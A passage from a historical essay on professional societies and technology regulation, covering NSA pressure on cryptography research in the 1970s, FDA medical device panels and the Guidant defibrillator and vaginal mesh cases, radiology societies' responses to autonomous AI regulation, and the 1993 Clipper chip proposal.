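The Senate committee largely cleared the NSA. It found that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient but had not tampered with the design, and that most of the scientists it consulted thought the DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years. In a 1979 speech, the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the charge that the agency had weakened the standard "totally false". According to the NSA history, however, the agency wanted a standard that would resist everything except a massive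 search of the keys. It helped to strengthen other parts of the design but pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

The critics were therefore right about the key but apparently wrong about the trapdoor. Some of the NSA's changes seem to have protected the DES against differential cryptanalysis, an attack few outsiders then knew about, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). But because of the secrecy, even experts could not tell in 1977 whether the changes had improved the DES or sabotaged it.

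### The Meyer letter

In July 1977, the month the DES took effect, the IEEE received a letter from a member, Joseph Meyer, who gave only a home address. The institute was about to hold a symposium on information theory at Cornell University, with several papers on cryptography. Meyer warned that publishing such work could break the arms-export rules and expose the authors and the IEEE to prosecution.

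The threat had some basis in law. Encryption devices were on the US Munitions List alongside weapons, so anyone exporting the devices, or unpublished technical data about them, needed a State Department licence. Telling foreigners about such data counted as an export, even at a symposium in the United States. The rules exempted published material, but the government could treat publication itself as the violation. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) gives the maximum penalty for a wilful breach as a $100,000 fine and two years in prison.

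E. K. Gannett, an IEEE official, forwarded the letter to members of the Information Theory Group without comment. Reporters at *Science* soon discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. The IEEE deliberated and decided to go ahead with the symposium.

Hellman was due to appear with two students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, and asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. Three days before the symposium, the lawyer concluded that they could legally publish. He added informally that Stanford would defend Hellman in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. He advised against letting the students speak. They were not Stanford employees, so the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills, and a long court case would harm a young researcher more than a tenured professor. Merkle and Pohlig at first wanted to speak anyway but changed their minds after talking to their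 families. On 10 October they stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers, and the government took no action.

The IEEE had kept the meeting open, but the researchers looked to their universities for legal protection. The society's support helped students less than it helped professors whose universities would pay for a lawyer.

The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative. According to the NSA history, he did act on his own, but he had already been pressing the idea inside the agency, which was considering it among several ways to stop cryptography from becoming public. In May 1978 the Justice Department told the president's science adviser that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional where they required researchers to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The government did not publish this opinion, so for almost two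 years researchers did not know that the government's own lawyers largely agreed with them.

### From a draft law to a study group

In April 1978, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he had invented. Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. The government withdrew the order in June after protests. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in print.

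Inman, who had become director in the same month as Meyer's letter, first sought legislation. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict the spread of sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison for violators. It had no chance in a Congress that wanted fewer Pentagon controls on trade. He also went to see his critics. At Berkeley, he and the faculty failed to address each other's arguments for an hour, until Michael Heyman, the vice chancellor, asked his colleagues how they would deal with the problem if the admiral were telling the truth. The discussion turned to compromises, and the faculty asked for a go-between that both sides trusted.

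The American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, took on the task, and the NSF paid for it. The Public Cryptography Study Group first met on 31 March 1980. Its nine members were:

- representatives of the IEEE, its Computer Society, the Association for Computing Machinery, the American Mathematical Society and the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics;
- an official of the American Association of University Professors;
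- Heyman, and Werner Baum, who had been chancellor at Milwaukee when Davida received his secrecy order;
- Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's general counsel.

Davida represented the Computer Society. Schwartz, who represented one side of the dispute, agreed to write the statement of issues for the group to discuss.

He also proposed that members start by accepting that public cryptography could sometimes endanger national security, which they would have to take on faith because the evidence was secret. Most members resisted at first but came to accept this as a working hypothesis. In May 1980 they voted 7–1 to consider a system of restraint before publication, leaving open whether they would recommend one. They neither sought nor received the security clearances that would have let them examine the NSA's evidence.

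If members had been cleared to see the evidence, they could not have described it to the researchers they represented, who would then have had to trust them instead of the NSA. But without clearances, the group could judge only whether a procedure was tolerable, not whether it was needed. The House committee criticised the members for accepting the danger on faith. It also complained that by mid-September 1980 they still had not received the Justice Department's opinion, which bore on what the government could lawfully demand.

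Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who observed the May meeting, doubted that the group could have judged the evidence anyway. He wrote to Heyman that few members knew anything about cryptology and compared them to biologists assessing physics research. He added that some were, or had been, NSA consultants. The societies had supplied distinguished people, but cryptography was a small part of each society's work.

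### Voluntary review and its opponents

The NSA wanted a law under which publishing certain cryptographic work without its permission would be a crime. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, for two reasons. Members felt they had not been able to assess the need for secrecy clearly, and they thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Their ignorance of the evidence thus worked against the NSA as well as for it. They recommended a trial, which the National Research Council describes as a two-year experiment:

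1. After consulting the technical societies, the NSA would decide which areas of research to cover.
2. It would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
3. It would return each manuscript promptly and explain, as far as it could, any change, deletion or delay it wanted.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them named by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
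5. The author and the journal could still publish whatever they liked.

An earlier draft specified that the three members chosen by the science adviser would come from outside government and that all five would hold clearances. An appeal could therefore bring in people who had seen the evidence, but government officials would choose all of them, without input from the societies that had a say in what the NSA reviewed.

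Davida alone voted against the report. In a dissent opposing any restraint, he argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge directly usable in real systems. He had told a House subcommittee that microprocessors made it trivial to turn a theoretical procedure into a working encryption machine. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the report as proof that researchers accepted the need for controls. Hellman, the agency's best-known critic, voted in favour. According to the NSA history, he and others had come to believe that their work raised a legitimate security concern, but Inman had also done "some private jawboning" of Hellman.

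The eight-to-one vote probably overstates support for the plan among researchers. The IEEE's representative accepted it, but the representative of the IEEE's Computer Society opposed it. An NSF advisory committee of mathematicians and computer scientists called the plan a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's mission, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*. The committee preferred to inform the NSA of new papers and let the agency go to court if it wanted to stop one. A subcommittee of the university professors' association, which had a seat on the group, later protested too.

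### Forty-six papers

By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It judged that two had implications for national security, and it resolved both cases with the authors to everyone's satisfaction. According to the NSA history, the agency rarely asked for changes, and most were easy to make. The agency also helped lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir, who thanked it.

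Pierce nevertheless called the system a failure, and quoted the journalist James Bamford's remark that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. That remark seems somewhat exaggerated, because the field produced fewer than 100 papers a year and 46 would have been a sizeable share of its output. Some may have come from MIT, which already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. But participation was voluntary, and researchers who most distrusted the agency had the least reason to take part. The two troublesome papers are therefore weak evidence of how often dangerous results appeared across the field.

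The NSA also had objections. It disliked the precedent of a voluntary scheme and saw a danger in reviewing papers at the same time as journals did. Most of all, it feared that an author might publish a "blockbuster", a paper reporting a radical breakthrough, without showing it to the agency first. It expected this risk to grow as companies drew more people into cryptography.

In 2014 Inman told Stanford Magazine that the damage had been smaller than he feared, because foreign users adopted strong encryption more slowly than he had expected. He also said that, in hindsight, he would have been more interested in how quickly good encryption could reach American companies. His remarks suggest that the Study Group's working hypothesis deserved more scrutiny than its members could give it, though they do not prove that the NSA's original evidence was weak.

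### A small field grows

Wallerstein doubted that the arrangement would suit other sciences, for three reasons. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another. The NSA used cryptography itself and could judge a paper competently. Few papers caused a problem. He thought that in most fields the government would find it much harder to tell whether a single paper threatened national security.

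The first of these conditions soon no longer held in cryptography itself. Inman recalled that researchers used the review process for about a decade, but it "fell apart" as the uses of encryption multiplied. The National Research Council, however, wrote in 1996 that the procedure was still in effect. Authors probably stopped sending papers gradually, without anyone formally abolishing the procedure.

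Cryptographers were meanwhile forming their own organisation, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). IACR's *Registrants at the first Crypto Conference* lists people from universities, Bell Laboratories, IBM and several foreign institutions, as well as an NSA official. At Crypto '82, held in Santa Barbara the next year, the organiser, David Chaum, proposed an international body, and those present nominated a planning committee of seven. The committee adopted IACR's name as a working title at the end of the conference. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking who sat on the committee, wrote in a report reprinted in *Accounts of IACR Formation* that the association would coordinate conferences, run some of them and publish a bulletin.

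Four of the seven, including Diffie, worked for companies, and one worked for Sandia National Laboratories, a government nuclear weapons laboratory. Chaum was the only one at a university. The new association had the specialists Deavours had found lacking on the Study Group, but its founders did not plan for it to represent them in Washington. When the government proposed new controls on encryption in 1993, the broader computing societies did most of that work.

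## Medical specialists and device rules, from the 1976 law to diagnostic AI

Companies design and sell medical devices, doctors choose and implant them, and the regulator depends on both to report problems. Before 1976, new drugs needed approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but most devices did not. Some of the new devices were dangerous. *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* describes lawsuits over pacemakers that failed to fire or fired at the wrong time, and more than 200,000 claims over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused infections, sterility and deaths. In 1969 President Nixon endorsed a full review of device safety. A committee under Theodore Cooper of the National Institutes of Health carried out the review and recommended stricter rules for riskier devices. Congress adopted this approach in the Medical Device Amendments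 of May 1976.

### Classes and panels

The law sorts devices into three classes.

| Class | Typical devices | What the FDA requires |
|---|---|---|
| I | Bandages, tongue depressors | General rules on manufacturing and labelling |
| II | Powered wheelchairs, most imaging software | General rules plus performance standards or, since 1990, "special controls" such as specified tests |
| III | Implanted defibrillators, heart valves | Premarket approval, in which the maker shows that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials |

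A company can avoid premarket approval if it shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. This shorter route is called 510(k), after a section of the statute.

Companies were selling more than 1,700 types of device when the law passed, and the FDA had to assemble expert panels to classify them. A panel recommended a class, and the FDA then put the proposal through notice and comment, according to *The FDA Reclassification of Cervical Pedicle and Lateral Mass Screws*. The panels followed medical specialties, so cardiologists judged heart devices and orthopaedic surgeons judged artificial joints. Congress also gave consumers and manufacturers one nonvoting representative each.

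The FDA did not finalise the last panel recommendations until 1988, according to *Left to Their Own Devices*. About 8% of the older device types were in Class III, but they could stay on the market until the FDA called for evidence. Meanwhile, companies could base new 510(k) applications on them. In 1990 Congress told the agency to clear the backlog by December 1996. The specialists had identified the riskiest devices, but the FDA had too few staff to act on all their advice.

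Panels now also advise on individual products. The FDA has 18 device panels, and each meeting includes a public hearing, as *Regulatory scripting* explains. Professional societies often speak there, sometimes about procedures their members are paid to perform. In January 2011 a panel voted 7–3 to recommend wider use of a stent that opens the carotid artery in the neck. The president-elect of the Society for Cardiovascular Angiography and Interventions, whose members place such stents, told BioWorld that it was the only society to speak.

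The FDA need not follow a panel's advice, although *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* describes that advice as highly influential. *US FDA Advisory Panel Members’ Assessment of Premarket Approval Process* surveyed 64 panel members. Only 46% said the main trials were frequently well designed, and 89% wanted the FDA to consult panel members on the design beforehand. Most also wanted a session with only panel members present, so that they could speak more honestly. Such a session would conflict with the public deliberation that gives panels much of their legitimacy.

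Private standards are a less visible channel of influence. Congress expected the FDA to write performance standards for Class II devices, but the agency wrote very few. Since 1997 companies have been able to declare that a device meets an FDA-recognised standard, often one from an engineering or industry body. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, for example, brings manufacturers, clinicians and FDA staff together on its committees. In February 2026 the FDA replaced its own rules on manufacturers' quality systems with an international standard, ISO 13485, as the American College of Radiology (2026) noted in comments to the agency. Manufacturers have more formal power in standard-setting than on the FDA's panels, because their employees can vote on a standard.

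### A defibrillator that short-circuited

An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock to stop it. In October 2001 Joshua Oukrop, a college student with a genetic heart disease, received one made by the Guidant Corporation. Doctors checked it every three months and found no problem. In March 2005 he died suddenly on holiday in Utah. The device had short-circuited when it tried to deliver a shock.

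Barry Maron, one of his cardiologists, described the case to the Senate Judiciary Committee in Maron (2006), *Need for Reform in the Medical Device (Implantable Defibrillator) Industry*. At a meeting with four Guidant executives, he learned that the company had known of the defect for more than three years. Guidant had recorded 25 similar failures and changed its manufacturing twice in 2002 to prevent them, but it had not told doctors or patients and had kept selling units made before the changes. The executives defended their silence, and Maron told them, "I think this is going to be the biggest mistake you could ever make."

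The *New York Times* began reporting the affair in May 2005. In June Guidant recalled about 29,000 devices at the FDA's urging (Meier, *Citing Flaws Maker Recalls Heart Devices*, 2005). The company also disclosed that two other models had repeatedly short-circuited. A court later unsealed a detailed draft letter warning doctors, which Guidant had decided in January 2005 not to send (FDAnews, *Court Documents Show Guidant Waited to Warn Physicians, Patients of Device Hazards*). In April 2010 Guidant pleaded guilty to criminal charges over its reporting of the failures and agreed to pay more than $296 million (Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, *Defibrillator Maker Pleads Guilty to Not Reporting Safety Problems*, 2010).

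Maron, his colleague Robert Hauser and a newspaper exposed the problem. The Heart Rhythm Society, the professional body for specialists in abnormal heart rhythms, became prominent only afterwards.

### The 2005 conference

On 16 September 2005 the Heart Rhythm Society and the FDA held a joint conference in Washington. The society's *Proceedings Document from the Policy Conference on Pacemaker and ICD Performance* (2005) lists speakers from the FDA, Guidant, Medtronic, St. Jude Medical and Biotronik, as well as doctors, two patients, a nurse and a law professor.

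The FDA received more than 180,000 reports of device problems a year, but many were incomplete. Doctors often failed to report a fault because they thought it was a random failure, or because they blamed a death on heart disease and never examined the device. One participant asked whether the matter ended when a manufacturer said nothing was wrong. An FDA official replied that it did, unless other reports suggested a problem.

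Participants disagreed most about when a company should warn doctors. Joseph Smith of Guidant pointed out that even a device with 99% reliability could fail in hundreds of patients if tens of thousands had it. A replacement might be no safer overall than a device with a known but rare defect, and the surgery to replace it is risky. Canadian researchers later found complications in 43 of 533 replacements, including two deaths, while the Mayo Clinic counted nine in 732, according to Medical Device Daily. These figures give doctors good reason to leave some defective devices in place, but they do not justify a company withholding the information doctors need to decide, or selling old stock after correcting the fault.

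Doctors also disagreed about how common a fault had to be before they wanted to hear about it. Michael Barber, a heart-rhythm specialist, had surveyed more than 100 colleagues who implanted many devices. Of the 37 who replied, some wanted to know about a fault that affected one device in 5,000, while others wanted to know only if it affected one in 1,000. A patient on one panel said that if a carmaker could write to her about a loose bolt, the maker of her defibrillator could write to her too.

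Several participants called for an independent body to analyse failures, and one asked, "who guards the guards?" A panellist maintained that the industry had lost the public's trust but physicians had not. This claim was convenient for the hosts, because the conference had identified doctors' own failure to report and return devices as one of the gaps.

### Recommendations and objections

The society appointed a task force that included Hauser and William Maisel, a Boston cardiologist who had studied device failures with FDA researchers. It published a draft in April 2006 and the final version, Carlson, Wilkoff and colleagues (2006), *Recommendations from the Heart Rhythm Society Task Force on Device Performance Policies*, that October. The American College of Cardiology Foundation and the American Heart Association endorsed it. The main proposals were:

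- doctors should return every device they remove, even if it seems to work, and try to examine devices after a patient's death;
- manufacturers should publish regular performance reports in a standard form;
- experts who are not full-time employees of the industry or the FDA should review the data and advise on warnings;
- manufacturers should notify doctors first and then write to patients directly;
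- the National Cardiovascular Data Registry, a database of ICD implants, should cover more patients and follow them for longer;
- the FDA should stop using the word "recall" in public statements about implanted devices.

The task force declined to set a failure rate that would automatically trigger a warning, leaving each case to the expert committees. The central dispute of the 2005 conference therefore became who would sit on those committees.

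Doctors objected to "recall" because patients took it to mean that a surgeon had to remove the device. "It frightens patients, and it is inaccurate," Hauser said in Johnson (2006), *Proposed ICD Guidelines Emphasize Transparency*. Dwight Reynolds, the society's president, told Cardiovascular Device Update that good physicians had removed devices unnecessarily because of the word. But dropping the word would also have made manufacturers' faults sound less alarming. The society paired the change with direct letters to patients, which made it harder to dismiss as a favour to industry.

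Timothy Samsel, Medtronic's vice president of regulatory affairs, replied to the draft at a public meeting in Boston. He said that fewer than 1% of ICDs typically malfunctioned, and that most reported problems involved battery charging times and did not affect how the device worked. He opposed extending the registry beyond Medicare patients because the proposal failed to account for differences between groups of patients. He also doubted that doctors would find every failure report useful. The Gray Sheet's *Industry And FDA Question Key Heart Rhythm Society Recommendations* shows that other companies also opposed the registry proposal.

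Samsel supported an independent panel but pointed out that the company would pay the panellists, require them to keep its information confidential and remain free to ignore their advice. Hauser thought a company would rarely dare to ignore it, but Samsel's concerns about payment and confidentiality were sound.

His claim about reliability was less convincing. Maisel and the FDA researchers found that from 2000 to 2002 doctors replaced ICDs because of malfunctions at a rate of 26.8 per 1,000 implants, more than three times the mid-1990s rate. They probably undercounted malfunctions, because they had data only on devices that doctors removed and manufacturers confirmed as faulty.

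The FDA's objections were mostly practical. Bram Zuckerman, who directed its division of cardiovascular devices, said that "recall" was written into the agency's regulations and that the agency could not change it quickly. The society's lawyer advised that the FDA could change the term without Congress. The proposals for more surveillance needed money, and the society's leaders discussed the agency's budget with two senators.

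### What changed

According to Patient Care Online's *Heart Rhythm Society Urges Tougher Post Market Device Surveillance*, the FDA thanked the society almost immediately and seemed inclined to adopt its recommendations. The agency was already setting up a panel to advise on devices after their sale and had named Maisel as chairman. In 2010 it hired him as chief scientist of its device centre. Haas described such appointments as the route by which epistemic communities gain lasting influence.

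The FDA still uses the word "recall" for implanted devices, and in October 2023 it held a joint webinar with the Heart Rhythm Society that explained, among other things, how the FDA decides on recalls, according to the society's *Understanding the FDA's Role in Regulating Medical Devices*.

The society's share of the credit for other changes is harder to measure. Guidant had put its approach to device reporting on its website by the time of the Boston meeting, but it was also responding to a scandal and to a report from its own independent panel. The FDA later required an identification code on devices so that it could trace them. At the 2005 conference, an FDA official had already listed device identification among the agency's possible next steps.

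The society filled one gap itself by publishing *Recommendations from the Heart Rhythm Society Task Force on Lead Performance Policies* (Maisel, Hauser and colleagues, 2009). A doctor at the conference had said that he saw more trouble with leads, the wires that connect a device to the heart, than with the devices.

### Advising on its own members

In January 2011 the society said it would advise the Justice Department on practice guidelines in an investigation of ICD implants. BioWorld reported that the inquiry would cover physicians as well as manufacturers. St. Jude Medical had recently agreed to pay $16 million to settle allegations that it had paid doctors to use its devices. Also that January, Sana Al-Khatib of Duke University and her colleagues reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that more than 22% of ICD implants fell outside the evidence-based guidelines.

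The society had helped to write those guidelines, so it had the relevant expertise. But the doctors under scrutiny included its members, and a former president, Anne Curtis, had told a reporter in 2006 that "you could argue that we're not implanting enough in the United States". Her clinical argument was that most people whose hearts suddenly stop die before anyone can treat them, so waiting for clearer signs of danger leads to deaths.

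The society also depended on the companies. Charles Ornstein and Tracy Weber reported for ProPublica in May 2011 that makers of drugs, catheters and defibrillators supplied nearly half of its $16 million income in 2010. Twelve of its 18 directors were paid speakers or consultants for such companies.

None of this shows that the society's advice was wrong. Analysts at Wells Fargo expected its announcement to shrink the US market for ICDs by about 10% in the near term, because doctors would select patients more carefully. If they were right, the society's cooperation cost its members and sponsors money. In 2015 the Justice Department announced settlements of more than $250 million with nearly 500 hospitals over implants that broke Medicare's rules on timing.

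### Payments to society leaders

The broadest evidence on such ties comes from Moynihan, Albarqouni and colleagues' 2020 *BMJ* study, *Financial ties between leaders of influential US professional medical associations and industry*. They chose one influential association for each of the ten most costly disease areas in the United States and identified 328 people who had served on the associations' boards or councils between 2017 and 2019. They then searched for these leaders in Open Payments, a federal database in which drug and device companies must disclose payments to doctors, covering each leader's time in office, the four years before and the year after.

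Of the 328 leaders, 235 (72%) had financial ties to industry. Among the physician leaders, 80% did. The payments totaled almost $130 million, with a median of $31,805 per leader with ties. About $105 million was for research, and most of that went to institutions where the leader ran a study. Another $25 million was for general payments such as consulting fees, royalties, travel and meals.

| Association | Leaders | Share with ties | General payments | Research payments |
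|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society of Clinical Oncology | 30 | 80% | $1.5m | $54.1m |
| American College of Cardiology | 26 | 88% | $2.0m | $21.0m |
| North American Spine Society | 32 | 75% | $9.5m | $1.0m |
| Orthopaedic Trauma Association | 14 | 93% | $4.7m | $0.3m |
| American College of Physicians | 41 | 61% | $0.4m | $0.2m |
| American Psychiatric Association | 43 | 37% | $0.1m | $0.2m |

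The headline total combines different kinds of financial relationship. An oncologist whose hospital receives money to run a trial has less to gain personally than a surgeon who collects royalties on an implant. Judged by personal gain, the two surgical associations, whose members use many devices, had the closest ties. Only two of the ten associations published leaders' financial interests next to their names.

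Moynihan and colleagues also checked 28 of the associations' most widely used guidelines for warnings about unnecessary diagnosis or treatment. Six mentioned the problem explicitly and four implicitly. The study did not test whether leaders with more industry money took different positions, so it shows that industry had an opportunity to influence them but not whether it did. The sample left out the Heart Rhythm Society and the radiology societies.

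Later data suggest that such ties are common throughout the profession. Ahmed Sayed and colleagues reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2024 that companies had paid US physicians $12.1 billion between 2013 and 2022, and that 57% of eligible physicians had received at least one payment. Orthopaedic surgeons received the most of any specialty. Barring everyone with ties from office would exclude many of a society's experts, but a society could still bar those who had received large personal payments.

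### Vaginal mesh

Surgeons use synthetic mesh to treat two common conditions in women. In pelvic organ prolapse, the bladder, womb or bowel drops and presses into the vagina. In stress incontinence, urine leaks when a woman coughs or exercises, and a narrow strip of mesh called a sling can support the urethra. Hernia mesh was on sale before 1976 and was later placed in Class II, so companies could bring vaginal mesh to market through 510(k) without new clinical trials.

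In July 2011 the FDA warned that serious complications of mesh placed through the vagina for prolapse were "not rare". The mesh could wear through the vaginal wall and lead to bleeding, pain during sex and repeated operations. The agency also said it had no clear evidence that mesh gave better results than repair with the patient's own tissue. That September most members of an FDA panel favoured moving prolapse mesh to Class III.

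Some hospitals and insurers considered banning mesh altogether. The American Urogynecologic Society, whose members perform these operations, opposed any such ban in a position statement of 2013. It gave several clinical reasons:

- slings for incontinence had much stronger evidence behind them than prolapse mesh, and the FDA had not proposed to restrict them;
- prolapse mesh could still be the best choice for some women, such as those whose earlier repair had failed or who were too ill for longer abdominal surgery;
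- a ban would stop the studies that the FDA had just ordered manufacturers to carry out;
- hospitals could reduce complications by allowing only properly trained surgeons to operate.

The society also argued that the choice belonged to the patient and her surgeon. That argument depends on surgeons knowing the risks and explaining them, which many injured women said had not happened.

The society's distinction between the two uses has held up fairly well in the United States, where slings remain on sale, but its defence of prolapse mesh has not. In a large British trial that Cathryn Glazener and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2017, mesh did not improve women's outcomes over the first two years, and more than one woman in ten had a mesh complication. The FDA moved prolapse mesh to Class III in 2016. In April 2019 it ordered the last two manufacturers to stop selling it for repair through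 the vagina, because they had not shown that its benefits outweighed its risks.

England went further and paused most mesh surgery in 2018, including slings. An independent review led by Baroness Cumberlege heard from hundreds of affected patients and reported in 2020 that the health system had been "disjointed, siloed, unresponsive and defensive". She recommended a public register of doctors' financial interests. The specialists knew the operations best, but women who had lost confidence in their surgeons often complained elsewhere, so a society of surgeons was poorly placed to judge how common the harm was.

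### Radiologists and autonomous AI

Radiology was the first specialty to face these questions about AI on a large scale. More than three quarters of the 1,000-plus AI devices the FDA has cleared are for radiology, according to the Radiological Society of North America (2026). Most assist a radiologist, for example by marking a possible tumour or moving an urgent scan up the queue.

In February 2020 the FDA held a workshop at which several developers proposed ways to authorise AI that would read images on its own. The American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America objected in a joint letter that summer. They doubted that the FDA could assure the safety of such software without more testing and surveillance, and said that safe autonomous reading was "a long way off" (Oakes 2020, *Radiologists to FDA*). They asked the agency to wait until it could learn from wider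 use of supervised AI. They also wanted developers to test software on varied patients and equipment at several sites.

The societies supported the last request with research showing that algorithms often performed poorly across varied groups of patients, according to Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. But autonomous AI could also replace the societies' members, and their letter gave no criteria for ending the delay. Certification in Europe came sooner than the letter implied, in 2022, when the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained approval for software that reports healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist.

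A proposal from the end of the first Trump administration is a better test of their motives because it concerned software that helps radiologists. The outgoing health secretary proposed permanently exempting several kinds of device from 510(k) review, including AI for detection, diagnosis and triage. The American College of Radiology's *Radiology Societies Urge HHS to Reject Proposed Deregulation of Specific AI Software* (2021) records that the two societies and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine urged the department to reject the plan. The new administration withdrew it in April 2021. Fear of replacement does not explain their opposition very well, but concern about liability might.

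### A committee for digital health

The FDA's 18 device panels are organized by medical specialty, but AI raises similar problems in all of them. In 2023 the agency created a Digital Health Advisory Committee to advise on these problems. The committee first met in November 2024 to discuss how the FDA should evaluate devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images and can give different answers to the same question. It met again in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health.

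The committee's first chair, Ami Bhatt, is a cardiologist and the chief innovation officer of the American College of Cardiology, though she does not represent the college on the committee. No single specialty can dominate the committee as cardiologists dominate a heart panel. But few members may know a given clinical use well, so the committee is better suited to general questions than to decisions on particular products.

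### The petition of 2025

In October 2025 the consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes imaging AI. Under the proposal, a manufacturer that already had one 510(k) clearance for this kind of software could release later products without FDA review. The manufacturer would have to monitor the products' performance and sell them only to sites that trained their users. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai argued that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and that regulation was the reason AI assisted with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks.

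The Radiological Society of North America opposed the petition outright. It argued that success with one product is little evidence that the next will work, since software trained on mammograms has not been trained to find lung nodules. It also argued that errors could go unnoticed, because a missed tumour is less obvious than a broken machine. The society wanted the FDA to require "predetermined change control plans", which are now voluntary. In these plans, a manufacturer describes future changes to its software for the FDA to approve in advance. The society also wanted doctors as well as vendors to report problems to the FDA.

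The American College of Radiology took no clear side and listed ten changes it would want if the FDA granted the petition. It had asked its members for their views in January 2026 but did not say how many replied. Members worried about safety, work and money. Hospitals would have to check the software themselves, which insurers do not pay for. Products without FDA clearance might not qualify for the billing codes that doctors use to get paid, and courts might hold radiologists to a different standard.

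Some of the college's conditions would have protected both patients and its own members. It wanted manufacturers to supply the software only to sites whose main users could interpret the images without it. Such users can catch some of the software's mistakes, but the rule would also have kept the work with radiologists and other imaging specialists. The college wanted every site to join an independent national registry that compares the software's performance across hospitals, and gave its own registry, Assess-AI, as an example. It also suggested that its website could host public information about exempted products.

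The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. Most of the more than 45 comments had opposed it, according to Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency's most telling evidence came from its own files on one type of detection or diagnosis software. Over several years, it had put every application it eventually cleared on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests. Many of the manufacturers already had a clearance. This evidence supports the societies' main argument, but it also means the FDA might well have reached the same decision without them.

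The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would readily notice when the software went wrong. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often cannot tell a false alarm from a cancer without a biopsy. That weakens the petitioner's case, but it is also awkward for the societies, which in 2020 had presented a physician's oversight of each use as an essential safeguard. The college conceded in its letter that radiologists who disagree with the software rarely report it.

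Neither society estimated in its letter how many patients might be harmed by waiting for useful AI or for a radiologist. Their safety arguments were sound, and the FDA's records confirmed the most important one. But the societies weighed the risks of new software much more carefully than the harm from delay, and their members bear more of those risks than of that harm.

Companies have meanwhile moved closer to automating the radiologist's main product, the written report. In June 2026, Aidoc announced that the FDA had given "breakthrough" status to software that drafts chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). This status brings faster review but is not approval.

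On 1 December 2026 the American College of Radiology launched an accreditation programme for facilities that use AI. *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes it as the first in the world. The college will assess how facilities govern, introduce and monitor the software, beginning with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to Jeffries (2026), *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*. Participation is voluntary for now, as it was when the college's mammography programme began in 1987. In 1992 Congress made accreditation compulsory for mammography clinics, and the college became the main body that grants it.

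## Computing societies and encryption policy, 1993–2026

In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone, the first backed by a major corporation's marketing. The US government feared that a mass market in such devices would defeat lawful wiretaps. On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls using a secret NSA-designed method. The government would keep a copy of every chip's key.

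Officials would split each chip's key in two and give the halves to separate agencies. At the start of a call, the chip would transmit a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Investigators with legal authority could then collect both halves, decrypt the call's key and listen.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards, asked for comments on the plan. Almost all the written comments opposed it, according to the National Research Council, but NIST adopted it as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994. Congress had given NIST responsibility for civilian encryption standards in 1987, partly to limit the NSA's role in them. In 1989 the two agencies set up a joint working group. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the group's private discussions could delay, change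 or end work on a standard without the notice and oversight the law required. Officials at both agencies disagreed.

Five outside experts had examined the secret method at the government's invitation and found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a weakness elsewhere in the system. The receiving device checked the data block with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the government could not use its keys to decrypt it.

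### Three reports on government keys

Within days of the White House announcement, Barbara Simons, who chaired ACM's new US public policy committee, thought of convening an expert panel. Its ten members included the NSA official who coordinated technical support for Clipper, the head of the Justice Department's computer crime unit, a software industry lobbyist and a lawyer from a privacy group. Whitfield Diffie also took part. Stephen Kent, who chaired the panel, and Dorothy Denning, another member, had been among the government's five outside reviewers.

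The panel worked for ten months and used only unclassified sources (ACM, 1994). Its report, *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (Landau, Kent et al., 1994), has a chapter each on law enforcement, national security and privacy, and takes no position on Clipper. The panel found that everyone who had thought seriously about the subject wanted strong cryptography. People disagreed about how much harm would come from letting criminals use it and, even more, about how to weigh protection from crime against privacy. The panelists wrote as individuals, not on behalf of their employers or ACM's 85,000 members.

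Pielke would probably call this honest brokerage. But on the day ACM released the study, Simons's committee urged the White House to withdraw Clipper. ACM had one group to describe the dispute and another to take a side. This let government officials contribute to the study without endorsing the committee's view, though readers could easily have confused the study with the committee's position.

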